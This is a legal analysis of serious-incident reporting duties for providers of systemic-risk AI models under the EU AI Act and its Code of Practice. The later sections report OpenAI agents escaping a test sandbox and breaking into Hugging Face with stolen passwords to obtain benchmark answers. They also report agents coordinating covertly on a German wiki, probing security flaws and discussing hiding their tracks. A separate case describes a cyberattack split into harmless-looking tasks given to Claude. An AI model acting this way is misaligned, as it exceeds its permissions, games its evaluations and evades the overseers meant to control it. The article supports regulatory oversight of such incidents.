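# Serious incident reporting by providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk under the EU AI Act

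## The reporting duty, who owes it and the role of the Code of Practice

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Much of it regulates AI systems, meaning finished products such as a recruitment tool, according to their use. A shorter part, Chapter V, regulates the large models on which companies build such products, and Article 55 places extra duties on the developers of the most capable ones. Under one of these duties, a developer whose model contributes to a serious incident must record what happened and report it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. A serious incident is an event that leads to one of a short list of grave harms, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure.

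The AI Act sets out the binding duty to report serious incidents in one sub-paragraph. Most of the practical detail, such as how many days a company has to report and what to include in the report, is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 10 July 2025, which no company has to sign.

### Which models fall under the duty

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different downstream products. Because generality is hard to measure, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a threshold based on the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or elementary arithmetic steps, used to train a model. The Commission will normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training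 took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images from text or video from text. A model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) typically needs about that much. The test is only indicative. A model that can only transcribe speech does not qualify even at 10²⁴ FLOP, while a smaller model with unusually broad abilities can. The Guidelines do not bind providers, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

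All developers of general-purpose models have some duties on documentation and copyright, but only developers of models "with systemic risk" must report serious incidents. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the many products that use the model.

Most models are classed as having systemic risk because they have "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes such capabilities once cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times the first threshold. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, CSET (2025), named GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as models above this threshold. The threshold stays fixed until the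 European Commission changes it by delegated act, whereas the standard for "most advanced" rises as the field progresses, and the Commission does not read it as a fixed level of capability. As training runs grow, more models will cross 10²⁵ FLOP, and more of their developers will have a fair argument that their models are far less capable than the most advanced ones.

A developer must notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" once its model has crossed the threshold, or once it knows that the model will. The second condition usually applies first, because companies plan and allocate computing power long before a large training run begins. The Commission therefore expects them to estimate the total before the run starts and to notify it based on that estimate. They give the figure to two significant digits (for example, 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP) and describe how they arrived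 at it. A company whose estimate is below the threshold must keep monitoring the computing power it actually uses, in case later training takes the model over the threshold.

In its notification, the developer may argue that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. The developer must prove this, normally with actual or forecast benchmark results showing that the model is less capable than the leading models. In the Commission's view, safeguards do not show that a model presents no systemic risk, though they count towards the separate duty to reduce risk. Article 55, which includes the duty to report incidents, continues to apply until the Commission informs the developer that it accepts the argument. If the Commission rejects it, the duties apply from the moment the model first met the legal condition.

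The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts, if it decides that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, whatever its training compute. The duties then start when the Commission informs the developer, who can request a reassessment after six months at the earliest. If a developer should have notified the Commission that its model met the condition for classification but did not, the Commission can still designate the model and may fine the developer, and the duties date back to when the model met the condition. The developer therefore cannot defend a failure to report an incident by saying that its model had not been classified at the time.

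### Who counts as the provider

The duty falls on the model's provider. A provider is a person or body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for it. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, for example as a downloadable file or through an API (an interface through which other companies' software sends requests to the model). The duty applies to providers wherever they are based, but a provider from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing a model on the market.

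A company also places its model on the market if it builds the model into its own chatbot without selling access to the model itself, according to a recital of the Act reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The recital makes an exception for models used purely for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. But it also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, so it is unclear how far the exception applies to them.

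Most businesses in the supply chain are not providers in this sense. A firm that buys API access and sells an application built on it owes no reports under Article 55, but one that retrains someone else's model may. The Commission's indicative test is whether the retraining used more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. Even above that threshold, the new provider's obligations cover only its own modification, as the law firm Orrick notes in *EU Commission* (2025). The one-third test does not apply to the original developer. The Commission regards a model as the same model whatever its original developer later does to it.

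The reporting duty also applies to providers of open-source models with systemic risk. The Act exempts providers of open-source models from certain documentation duties, but even that exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

The AI Office, which receives the reports, is part of the Commission and has no separate legal standing as an agency. The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, restated that exclusive competence and enlarged the Office's remit over AI systems. The Office now also supervises a system built on a model when companies in the same corporate group make both, with some exceptions for sectors that have their own regulators. A recital of the same regulation calls on the Commission to give the Office enough permanent staff with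 technical expertise, which suggests that the legislators had some doubt about whether it would have them.

### What Article 55(1)(c) requires

Under Article 55(1)(c), providers must "keep track of, document, and report" to the AI Office, "without undue delay", "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures to address them". Where appropriate, they must also report to national competent authorities. CSET lists this duty alongside the three others in Article 55(1): to evaluate the model, to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and to keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure.

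The first step is keeping track of relevant information, which has to begin before any incident occurs. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues write in a recital of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* that this information is often dispersed and may be lost, overwritten or fragmented by the time a provider becomes aware of an incident. They conclude that providers need tracking processes in place beforehand. If that is also the right reading of the statute, a provider without such processes is in breach even if no incident has occurred.

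Besides reporting a serious incident, the provider must keep its own record of it, which the Commission may later want to compare with what it received. The Act sets no retention period for this record, but under the Code it is at least five years.

The AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but does not specify a number of days. A provider could argue that a delay is not undue while its engineers are still working out what happened. The Commission could answer that the provider can report what it knows and send the rest later. This is the approach in the Code of Practice, which sets deadlines of two to fifteen days for a first report, depending on the harm. The Act's phrase remains open for providers that have not signed the Code, though the Code's deadlines are the obvious standard for judging whether their reports are late.

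The term "relevant information" is equally open-ended. The Code lists nine items of information, which a signatory supplies to the best of its knowledge.

Point (c) requires a provider to report on "possible corrective measures", but does not itself require the provider to take them. That obligation has to come from elsewhere in Article 55(1), chiefly from the duty to mitigate systemic risks. The word "possible" includes measures the provider is still considering, so a provider could hardly justify delaying a report until it had completed a fix.

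Article 73 of the Act separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems (products for sensitive uses such as recruitment, or safety components of regulated goods) to report serious incidents to Member States' market surveillance authorities. Because Article 73 covers the product and Article 55 covers the underlying model, a single event can require one report from the product's maker and another from the model's developer.

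### From when the duty applies

Providers have owed the duty since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it for the first year. Its powers to request information, obtain access to models, order a recall or impose a fine began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) and the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Until then, the Commission expected providers to "informally collaborate" with the AI Office's technical staff.

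For models already on the market before 2 August 2025, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The later date may also cover some versions released after August 2025. The European Commission considers a model's life to begin with the large pre-training run that builds its general capabilities, and it counts everything the developer does to the model afterwards as part of the same model. A provider could therefore claim the later date for a version released in 2026 if it was built from a pre-training run whose first product reached the market in early 2025. It is unclear whether the Commission would accept that claim for a version with much greater capabilities.

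The Omnibus of July 2026 postponed the Act's main requirements for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 for one group and 2 August 2028 for the other. It did not change Article 55.

### What the Code of Practice changes in law

Outside experts, rather than the Commission, drafted the Code. The AI Office chose them as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups for their expertise and independence, which included having no financial interests at stake. The Safety and Security chapter, which contains the commitment on incident reporting, credits nine of them, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake.

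The drafters wrote the Code in rounds. Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2025), in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, record 427 submissions to an opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second, as well as workshops with model providers and meetings with Member States and the European Parliament. The Commission released the third draft on 11 March 2025, according to CADE's *EU Releases Third Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Act had called for a final version by 2 May, but it came out ten weeks late, on 10 July, which left providers just over three weeks before the duties began.

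Signing the Code is voluntary, and commentators have overstated its legal effect. According to a recital of the 2026 regulation, codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption of conformity. CSET wrote in July 2025 that the Code offers a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume that a company which follows the Code complies with the Act. But the Code's stated objectives already included a caveat, present in the third draft, that adherence does not constitute "conclusive evidence of compliance". Because codes create no presumption of conformity, the legislators also abolished the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act, an approval that CSET had still expected. Under the new Article 56(6), the Commission assesses whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, taking "utmost account" of the opinion of the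 European Artificial Intelligence Board, where the Member States sit, and publishes the result.

Signatories gain a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, because the Act lets providers rely for this purpose on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. Article 53(4) provides for this for general-purpose models, and Article 55(2) for those with systemic risk. (The 2026 recital cites Article 54(2) for the second, which appears to be a mistake, since Article 54 concerns authorised representatives.) If a signatory reports a cyberattack on the fourth day, within the Code's five-day limit, the Commission could still argue that four days was undue delay, but it would be arguing against a text that it had itself found adequate. A signatory that reports on the ninth day has not automatically broken the law, because the Code is not the law, but it has lost its best evidence of compliance.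 CSET also expects signatories to have a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, and the Commission has promised them particular support.

A provider that does not sign the Code has the same duty under Article 55(1)(c) and must show by other adequate means that it complies. The European Commission expects such providers to submit a report to the AI Office on how they intend to do so. For incident reporting, that would presumably mean describing their own tracking process, trigger for reporting and timetable. Their freedom to set these terms is probably narrow because, as CSET points out, the Code still indicates the depth and rigour that regulators will look for in any alternative. A provider that gave itself thirty days to report a cyberattack, for example, would have to justify that deadline.

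A harmonised standard would change the position more than the Code has. A European standardisation body develops such a technical standard at the Commission's request, and the EU then cites it in its Official Journal. Compliance with the standard brings a presumption of conformity, as far as the standard covers the obligation in question. The Commission would then need to show that a provider had failed in its duty despite following the standard. The third draft of the Code describes the text as a possible "bridge" to a harmonised standard, with updates expected along the way.

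### How the text changed between the third draft and Commitment 9

The commitment on incident reporting was close to its final form in the third draft of the Code of Practice, from March 2025. There it was Commitment II.12, one of sixteen for providers of models with systemic risk. In the final chapter it is Commitment 9 of ten. Both versions set out the details in four measures. By the third draft, the drafters had dropped key performance indicators and, by their own account, sharpened the reporting commitments instead. The wording of the incident reporting commitment changed in several places between the third draft and the final version.

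| Element | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The promise | "setting up processes" | "implementing appropriate processes and measures" |
| Link to the measures | "to the extent and under the conditions specified in" them | "as specified in" them |
| National authorities | report "as appropriate" | report "as applicable" |
| Resources | "adequate resourcing", in a trailing clause | a commitment of its own, in a separate sentence |

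Together, the edits make the promise somewhat firmer. A company can set up a process and then neglect it, but that is harder to reconcile with a promise to implement one. The final chapter also defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether by best practice, the state of the art or something better, which gives the AI Office a standard for judging a reporting process. The deleted words, "to the extent and under the conditions", would have let a signatory argue that it owed nothing beyond the letter of the four measures. Samwald and colleagues instead included a recital under which signatories accept a purposive reading of the whole chapter, with systemic risk in view. The smaller change, from "as appropriate" to "as applicable", seems to make informing a national authority depend less on the signatory's judgement and more on whatever other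 rules apply.

In both versions, signatories promise to report serious incidents across "the entire model lifecycle", and the Code expressly includes development before release in that lifecycle. The phrase goes beyond the wording of Article 55(1)(c).

The final chapter also has a recital on incident reporting, which has no counterpart in the general preamble of the third draft. It contains the argument about lost evidence and the statement that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". A company's lawyers will understandably worry about who else might one day read a root cause analysis, but this statement offers little reassurance. A recital in a voluntary code does not bind a court hearing a claim for damages, and it does not stop the Commission from using a report to start an investigation.

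The Code's protection for whistleblowers was weakened during drafting. The third draft committed signatories not to retaliate against workers who take information about systemic risks to the AI Office. The final text lists non-retaliation only as one of seven examples of what a healthy risk culture might look like. EU whistleblower law still applies, but the Code no longer has a separate commitment to protect the people most likely to know about an incident that their employer has not reported.

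## What counts as a serious incident

A provider must report an incident to the AI Office only if it is a "serious incident". Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines the term for the whole law as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of a short list of harms. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, a consultation paper from autumn 2025, explains each term in the definition, but it covers high-risk AI systems and expressly excludes reports under Article 55, so it is useful here only for comparison.

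### The harms in Article 3(49)

Any one harm from the list's four points is enough for an incident to count as serious, and the order of the points does not indicate severity, as *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (Karathanasis, 2024) points out.

Point (a) covers the death of a person or serious harm to a person's health. The Commission adapts its examples of serious harm from guidance on medical devices. They include a life-threatening illness, a temporary or permanent impairment of a body function, and a condition that puts someone in hospital. A psychological disease counts if it keeps the person from significant life activities, including day-to-day functioning.

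Point (b) covers a "serious and irreversible disruption" of the management or operation of critical infrastructure, meaning the facilities, networks and systems needed for an essential service such as energy, transport or drinking water. The Commission's examples include damage that forces an operator to rebuild physical infrastructure, the loss of patient data that nobody can reliably reconstruct, and a disabled power substation that takes years to replace. An AI-assisted attack that cut off a city's electricity for two days but left the equipment intact would not qualify, because the disruption would not be irreversible. It would still be a serious incident under point (a) if a patient died when a ventilator lost power.

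Point (c) is "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". It is the only point without the word "serious". Read literally, it would cover a single breach of equality or data protection law that affected one person. The Commission prefers a narrower reading because the Act requires reports only of serious incidents. Under this reading, infringements are reportable only if they significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale", such as when a recruitment system excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. The Commission's reason is weak support for a requirement of scale, because the four points are supposed to determine which incidents are serious.

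Point (d) covers serious harm to property or the environment. For property, the Commission asks whether the damage prevents the owner from using the property for its intended purpose, and adds that the loss should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price. This test works for a car or a machine but is much harder to apply to a website or database, which may have no purchase price and can often be restored from a backup. For the environment, the relevant factors are the original condition of the site and the extent, duration and reversibility of the damage.

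### From AI systems to models

The definition requires an incident or malfunctioning "of an AI system", but Article 55 applies to providers of the models inside such systems. Karathanasis saw this as a contradiction in May 2024, shortly before the EU adopted the Act.

The contradiction matters little in most cases, because a model can hardly harm anyone until someone runs it inside a system. A chatbot is a system, and so is an agent, which is a model set up to carry out tasks on its own using software tools. If either leads to a death, the event meets the definition, and the remaining question is whether the model contributed to it. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 115* supports this approach, stating that a provider should report when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". A recital cannot create an obligation alone, but courts use recitals to interpret the articles.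 The alternative reading would also leave Article 55(1)(c) with nothing to apply to.

The mismatch matters more when no system is running. If an intruder copies a model's weights (its trained parameters) from a company's servers, no AI system has malfunctioned and the theft has not yet hurt anyone. But it may be one of the most serious things that can happen to a developer of an advanced model, because the thief can now run the model without any of its safeguards.

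Karathanasis also points out that Recital 110 and Article 3(49) of the Act describe harm at different scales. The recital describes systemic risks in the plural, as "major accidents", "disruptions of critical sectors" and serious consequences for public health, while the article refers to the death of "a person". He compares the recital to what the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) calls an "AI disaster", an event that can exceed a community's capacity to cope. It would be unconvincing for a provider to argue from this that it need report only incidents of that size, because Recital 110 describes the risks that providers must assess and does not define the incidents that they must report. The Code also sets a reporting deadline for "a death of a person", in the singular.

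### The Code's categories and cybersecurity breaches

The Code leaves out the reference to AI systems. Under Measure 9.3, a signatory asks whether the "involvement of their model" led to one of several harms. Samwald and colleagues took most of these harms from the Act but added harm to cybersecurity.

| Harm | Article 3(49) of the Act | Measure 9.3 of the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure | Serious and irreversible disruption of its management or operation | Same |
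| Cybersecurity | Not listed | Serious breach, including loss of model weights and cyberattacks |
| Death | Death of a person | Same |
| Health | Serious harm to a person's health | Same, with "mental and/or physical" added |
| Fundamental rights | Infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect them | Same |
| Property and environment | Serious harm to either | Same |

The added category is broad and covers much of what went wrong in 2026. Under the Code's glossary, the loss of model weights, which the Code calls "(self-)exfiltration", includes mere access to the weights or associated assets in their secure storage by an unauthorised person or by the model itself.

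The Act does not appear to require providers to report a cybersecurity breach that leads to none of the harms in Article 3(49), because the list is closed and does not include cybersecurity. The Code is less clear. Measure 9.3 sets a reporting deadline for cybersecurity breaches, but the Code's glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions for terms the Act defines, including "serious incident". A signatory could therefore argue that the deadline applies only to breaches that also lead to a listed harm, such as an intrusion into a hospital network that leads to a patient's death.

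There are two good answers to that argument. First, Measure 9.3 treats a breach, like a death or harm to property, as a result that triggers a report by itself. Second, the theft of weights, which the measure gives as an example, will rarely cause a listed harm within days, so the example would be nearly useless if the category required such harm. The purposive reading that signatories have accepted also supports reporting a breach by itself. On balance, then, the Code calls for a report on a serious breach even if no other listed harm follows.

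If this is right, a provider that has not signed the Code probably has no duty to report such a breach, and a signatory is bound only by its commitment under the Code. The Commission would find it difficult to fine a signatory solely for failing to report, but it could treat that failure as a reason to doubt that the signatory complies with Article 55 in other respects.

Many breaches will come under the Act in another way. If attackers take personal data, point (c) may apply, since EU data protection law protects a fundamental right. But point (c) applies only if somebody has infringed an obligation, and a company that suffers a break-in has not necessarily broken the law. Stolen weights are also hard to fit into the Act's definition. The OECD's similar definition of an AI incident expressly includes breaches of laws that protect intellectual property, but the Act's does not mention them.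 The provider would therefore have to treat intellectual property as a fundamental right or as "property", and then explain how copying had harmed it.

The clearest example of a reportable breach so far occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a US platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI reported the incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

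### What "directly or indirectly" means

The European Commission's draft guidance uses a common legal test of causation, under which an incident causes a harm if the harm "in its concrete form" would not, or probably would not, have occurred without the incident. The cause can be indirect. In one of the guidance's examples, an AI system's incorrect analysis of a medical image counts as a cause of harm even though a doctor, relying on that analysis, chose the wrong treatment.

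The causal chain is usually longer for a model provider, because another company may have built the product and a third may be using it. The Code allows for this. It is enough that a signatory suspects a causal relationship between its model and the harm "with reasonable likelihood"; it does not need proof. Commitment 9 also ties the resources a signatory must devote to an incident to the degree of its model's involvement, which would make little sense if only a sole or main cause counted.

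The phrase "in its concrete form" matters when people use a model to do something they could have done anyway. For example, skilled hackers may be able to break into a company without help, but if a model allowed them to do so a month earlier, or to attack twenty companies instead of two, the concrete harm would have been different without the model, and the test is met.

Harm linked to a chatbot is a harder case. Suppose a man with depression talks to a chatbot most nights for several months and then takes his own life, and his family finds conversations in which the chatbot discussed methods with him. A death is on the list, so the argument would be about causation. The provider could point to his illness and other circumstances in his life. However, an indirect contribution is enough, and under the Code so is a reasonable suspicion. Conversations like these would normally justify that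 suspicion, but chatbot use alone would not, since a provider with a very large number of users will have many who die for unrelated reasons.

If he had survived with a severe psychological illness, the Code's reference to mental health would cover it. The Code also lists public mental health among the examples that signatories must consider when identifying systemic risks, which weakens the objection that one person's illness is not a systemic risk. Evidence would be harder to find, because psychological harm can develop over months and no single output may explain it. If the chatbot belongs to another company, the model provider may never see the conversations.

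Harm that several AI systems cause together is also difficult to attribute. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, criticise the draft guidance for assuming that one system causes one incident. They cite the German fuel market, where pricing algorithms began reacting to one another and prices rose without explicit coordination. This is a concern for Article 55 because each of several model providers could claim that its own model had not caused the result. In the fuel example, however, the greater obstacle is that the list of harms does not include higher prices, unless "harm to property" covers overpaying for fuel.

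### Misuse by users

When a criminal uses a model to attack someone, the model may have worked as its developer intended, so it is less clear that there has been an "incident or malfunctioning". The Commission's draft guidance describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, which fits a faulty product better than a capable one that someone misuses. The draft also limits causation to intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", so the definition excludes harm from misuse that could not reasonably have been foreseen.

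This limit should rarely help the provider of a general-purpose model. Providers have to assess certain dangers in advance, including cyber offences and threats from chemical and biological weapons (Financial Express, *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*, 2026). A provider that has assessed the risk of someone using its model for hacking can hardly claim that hacking was an unforeseeable misuse.

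Recital 115 and the Code both suggest that harm from users' deliberate misuse of a model can count as a serious incident. The recital covers incidents caused by the "use" of the model, and the Code's glossary defines use as use "by the Signatory or other actors". A signatory's report must also describe any "circumventions" of its safeguards, and the people who circumvent safeguards on purpose are mostly users.

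In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed what Fernández Ashman and colleagues describe as the largest reported cyberattack using AI agents, in which a state-linked group targeted critical industries. The attackers divided the operation into tasks that looked harmless, and Anthropic's model, Claude, carried them out without the context that would have shown their purpose. Fernández Ashman and colleagues think the attack would not clearly be reportable under the draft guidance on Article 73, because the harm accumulated over many tasks and did not come from a single event.

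That conclusion is too pessimistic for a model provider. A signatory would have to report the campaign as a cyberattack under Measure 9.3, which doesn't require the attack to be a single event. Under the Act alone, the difficulty would be the type of harm. Spies copy information and generally try to leave the victim's systems working, so there may be no serious harm to property or disruption of infrastructure. A non-signatory whose model had been used in such a campaign would have to report it if the stolen files led to an infringement of rights under point (c), for example because they contained personal data that the victim had failed to protect. If the files contained only engineering drawings, the provider might have nothing to report. It is strange that the legal duty depends on what the files contain, and this is probably the best illustration of why the drafters of the Code added cybersecurity.

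### Whether the harm must occur in the EU

Article 3(49) does not specify where the harm must occur. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report to the authorities of the Member State where the incident took place. Article 55 has no such territorial element, and providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk report to the AI Office, which is responsible for the whole EU.

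A provider could argue that the rest of the Act supplies the missing territorial limit, because it defines systemic risk by reference to the Union market and aims, among other things, to protect people against the harmful effects of AI "in the Union". On this reading, the provider would not have to report an accident in Brazil. But providers generally offer much the same model everywhere, so a failure that kills someone in Brazil could soon kill someone in Portugal. If providers reported only deaths in the Union, the AI Office would often learn of a defect too late to prevent those deaths.

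The broader reading is more persuasive for death and harm to health, property or the environment, where the text contains no geographical limit. Point (c) is different because it requires an infringement of Union law, which many events outside Europe will not involve. Point (b) is an intermediate case. The Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure from an EU directive on the resilience of critical entities, but the wording describes the infrastructure's function, not its location.

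OpenAI's report about Hugging Face is consistent with the broader reading, since it concerned an attack on a US platform. But the report does not settle the legal question, because a company may report an event out of caution.

### The DseWiki incident

DseWiki, a German-language wiki for software developers, was dormant until OpenAI's agents began using it as a noticeboard, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* (2026). Researchers Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen uncovered this. They counted 14,666 edits on 4,584 pages between 11 May and 2 July 2026 and attributed them to 3,103 agents, according to EFE's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). TNW gives a figure of roughly 18,000 posts.

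The agents stored results on the wiki, exchanged links and answers, and left hints for later agents. Some tried to get around their restrictions and exploit security flaws in the site. Reuters journalists Rabiega and Ersen (2026) report in *EU* that the agents also discussed how to hide their tracks. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September and called it misalignment, which means that the models behaved in ways their developer did not intend.

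The incident does not clearly fit any of the harms the Act lists. Nobody was hurt and no infrastructure failed. The wiki's owner might claim serious harm to property, but the site was dormant, so there was little use to disrupt, and wikis usually keep earlier versions of their pages. TNW reports that nothing was stolen and that nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. OpenAI therefore probably had no duty under the Act alone to report the incident, even if the duty covers unreleased models.

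Under the Code, which OpenAI has signed, whether the incident counts as serious depends on what the agents did to the site's security. Anyone can edit an open wiki, so filling one with messages is an abuse of the site but not obviously a breach. If the agents did get past the site's protections, the incident is much closer to a "serious cybersecurity breach", although a breach of a small wiki with no confidential data may not count as "serious".

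Whether OpenAI reported the incident is disputed. On 7 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier answered questions about the wiki. EFE, which published his remarks in Spanish, quotes him as saying that the Commission was "fully aware of the incident" and adding, "I can confirm that we have received an incident report from OpenAI." The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) gives a similar account in English. Regnier would not say when the report arrived.

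Rabiega and Ersen wrote that the report concerned the attack on the German website, and TNW repeated their account. EFE made the same connection in its headline. But on 18 September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face break-in but not the use of the German site. As support, Euractiv linked to its early September coverage of the Commission's warning that incident reporting is more than a "tick-box" exercise, a phrase Regnier used on 7 September. The two accounts may therefore be based on the same remarks.

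Regnier did not say which incident the report was about. The context suggests the wiki, but the Commission already had a report about Hugging Face, and he may have meant that one. Or OpenAI may have described the wiki in a report that was mainly about Hugging Face, since the Code allows a signatory to include similar incidents in the report on the first of them if they occur within the reporting period. Each account would then be partly right. TNW's article adds little support for the first account because it relies on Reuters. Euractiv published later and had recently been in touch with the Commission, but it quotes no one there as saying that OpenAI had failed to report the wiki.

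### The RubyGems incident

RubyGems is an online registry where programmers download packages of Ruby code. On 11 September 2026, independent security researchers wrote that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May and had, among other things, tried to exploit a recently discovered vulnerability. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit security flaws.

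A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not submitted a formal incident report. Euractiv presented this as a breach of the Act, but acknowledged later in the same article that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident has to be before it must be reported.

If OpenAI's version of events is right, there was nothing to report. Even if the researchers' version is right, the case for a duty to report is fairly weak, because they describe an attempt to exploit a vulnerability, and a failed attempt causes none of the listed harms. Calling the attempt a "breach" under the Code would also be a stretch. The answer would be different if the agents had altered a package, because programmers might then have installed the altered code on many other systems. OpenAI therefore has good reason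 to find out what its agents did. "Could not confirm" is weaker than a denial, and a signatory has to report once it suspects with reasonable likelihood that a serious breach has occurred.

Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" fairly restrictively, given that the Hugging Face incident was the worst of its known incidents. If so, the text of Article 3(49) gives that interpretation considerable support. The Commission has nevertheless kept asking questions, and by 24 November it was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

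### Near misses

DseWiki and, if the researchers are right, RubyGems look like near misses. The Code defines a near miss as "a situation in which a serious incident could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". Article 3(49) excludes such situations, because it applies only when an incident "leads to" a listed harm. Karathanasis notes that the legislators defined a serious incident as a risk that has materialised, even though they based the Act as a whole on risk. The OECD has a separate term, "serious AI hazard", for an event that could plausibly lead to a serious incident.

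Under the Code, companies use near misses mostly in their own risk management. A signatory considers them when it identifies systemic risks. It must also reassess its Safety and Security Framework, the document that describes how it manages those risks, if near misses suggest that the risks from one of its models are no longer acceptable. Near misses involving similar models from other companies count too. Incident reports to the AI Office include near misses only if a serious incident has already occurred and the signatory has detected a pattern connected to it, which may include "individual or aggregate data on near misses".

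There is a strong case for requiring providers to report near misses too. Systemic risks include "reasonably foreseeable" negative effects as well as actual ones, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 110*, and a near miss is about the best evidence of what is foreseeable. The same failure may cause no damage in one place and a great deal in another, for reasons unrelated to the developer's safeguards. If the agents on DseWiki had chosen a hospital's website as their noticeboard, the consequences might have been very different. Providers must also assess the risk that AI will operate outside meaningful human control, but when thousands of agents do roughly that and nobody suffers a listed harm, the Act does not require the provider to tell the regulator.

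Other EU laws go further by covering potential harm. The NIS2 Directive, which governs cybersecurity in important sectors, requires companies to report incidents that are "capable of causing" severe disruption of their services. The directive on critical entities also covers events with the potential to disrupt an essential service. Supporters of near-miss reporting can cite these laws as evidence that it is workable. But the laws also make it harder to read near misses into Article 3(49), because they show that the legislators knew how to include potential harm and did not do so here. Covering near misses would probably require amending the Act or changing the Code.

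The usual objection is that the regulator would receive more reports than it could handle. The Commission makes a related point in its draft guidance, describing the focus on serious incidents as a filter against information that requires no action or awareness from the authorities. Agents probably misbehave in minor ways far more often than they do serious damage, and almost any blocked attempt to leave a test environment could count as a near miss. According to Financial Express, the AI Office gained 38 staff in the summer of 2026, who also have many other duties.

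This objection is stronger for Article 73, which applies to every company that makes a high-risk system. Far fewer companies have a model with systemic risk. The Commission sent its first formal requests for information to just over 30 AI providers, according to EFE, and some of those may not have such a model. The number of reports would depend mainly on the threshold. A rule could require an individual report only when agents had acted on outside systems without permission, and a periodic summary of everything else. That would have brought DseWiki to the AI Office's attention without sending the office thousands of reports of failed attempts. The Code already accepts aggregate data on near misses, so the change would be to ask for it before a serious incident has happened.

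## Incidents during testing, before a model is released

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and OpenAI had not released the model that played the largest part. The AI Act exempts much of what companies do with a model before they release it, so lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had any duty to report the break-in. The same doubt applies to three breaches by Anthropic's models. The question will probably come up again, because companies usually test a model's most dangerous abilities before release.

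### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. Arnold and Llerena (2026) report in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that OpenAI's researchers had switched off the classifiers that block high-risk cyber activity in its products, and had confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. OpenAI's own disclosure adds that the models had "reduced cyber refusals", meaning they were less likely to turn down a hacking task. This is a sensible way to run such a test, since testers learn little about the hacking ability of a model that refuses to hack. But it also meant that the usual safeguards were off when the agents got out of the sandbox.

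The agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the benchmark OpenAI was using. They also used stolen passwords, according to Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm. Arnold and Llerena write that nobody seems to have explicitly told the agents to do any of this. A second-hand account on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI's rogue AI agents hacked a private company*, dates the start of the attack on Hugging Face to 11 July 2026.

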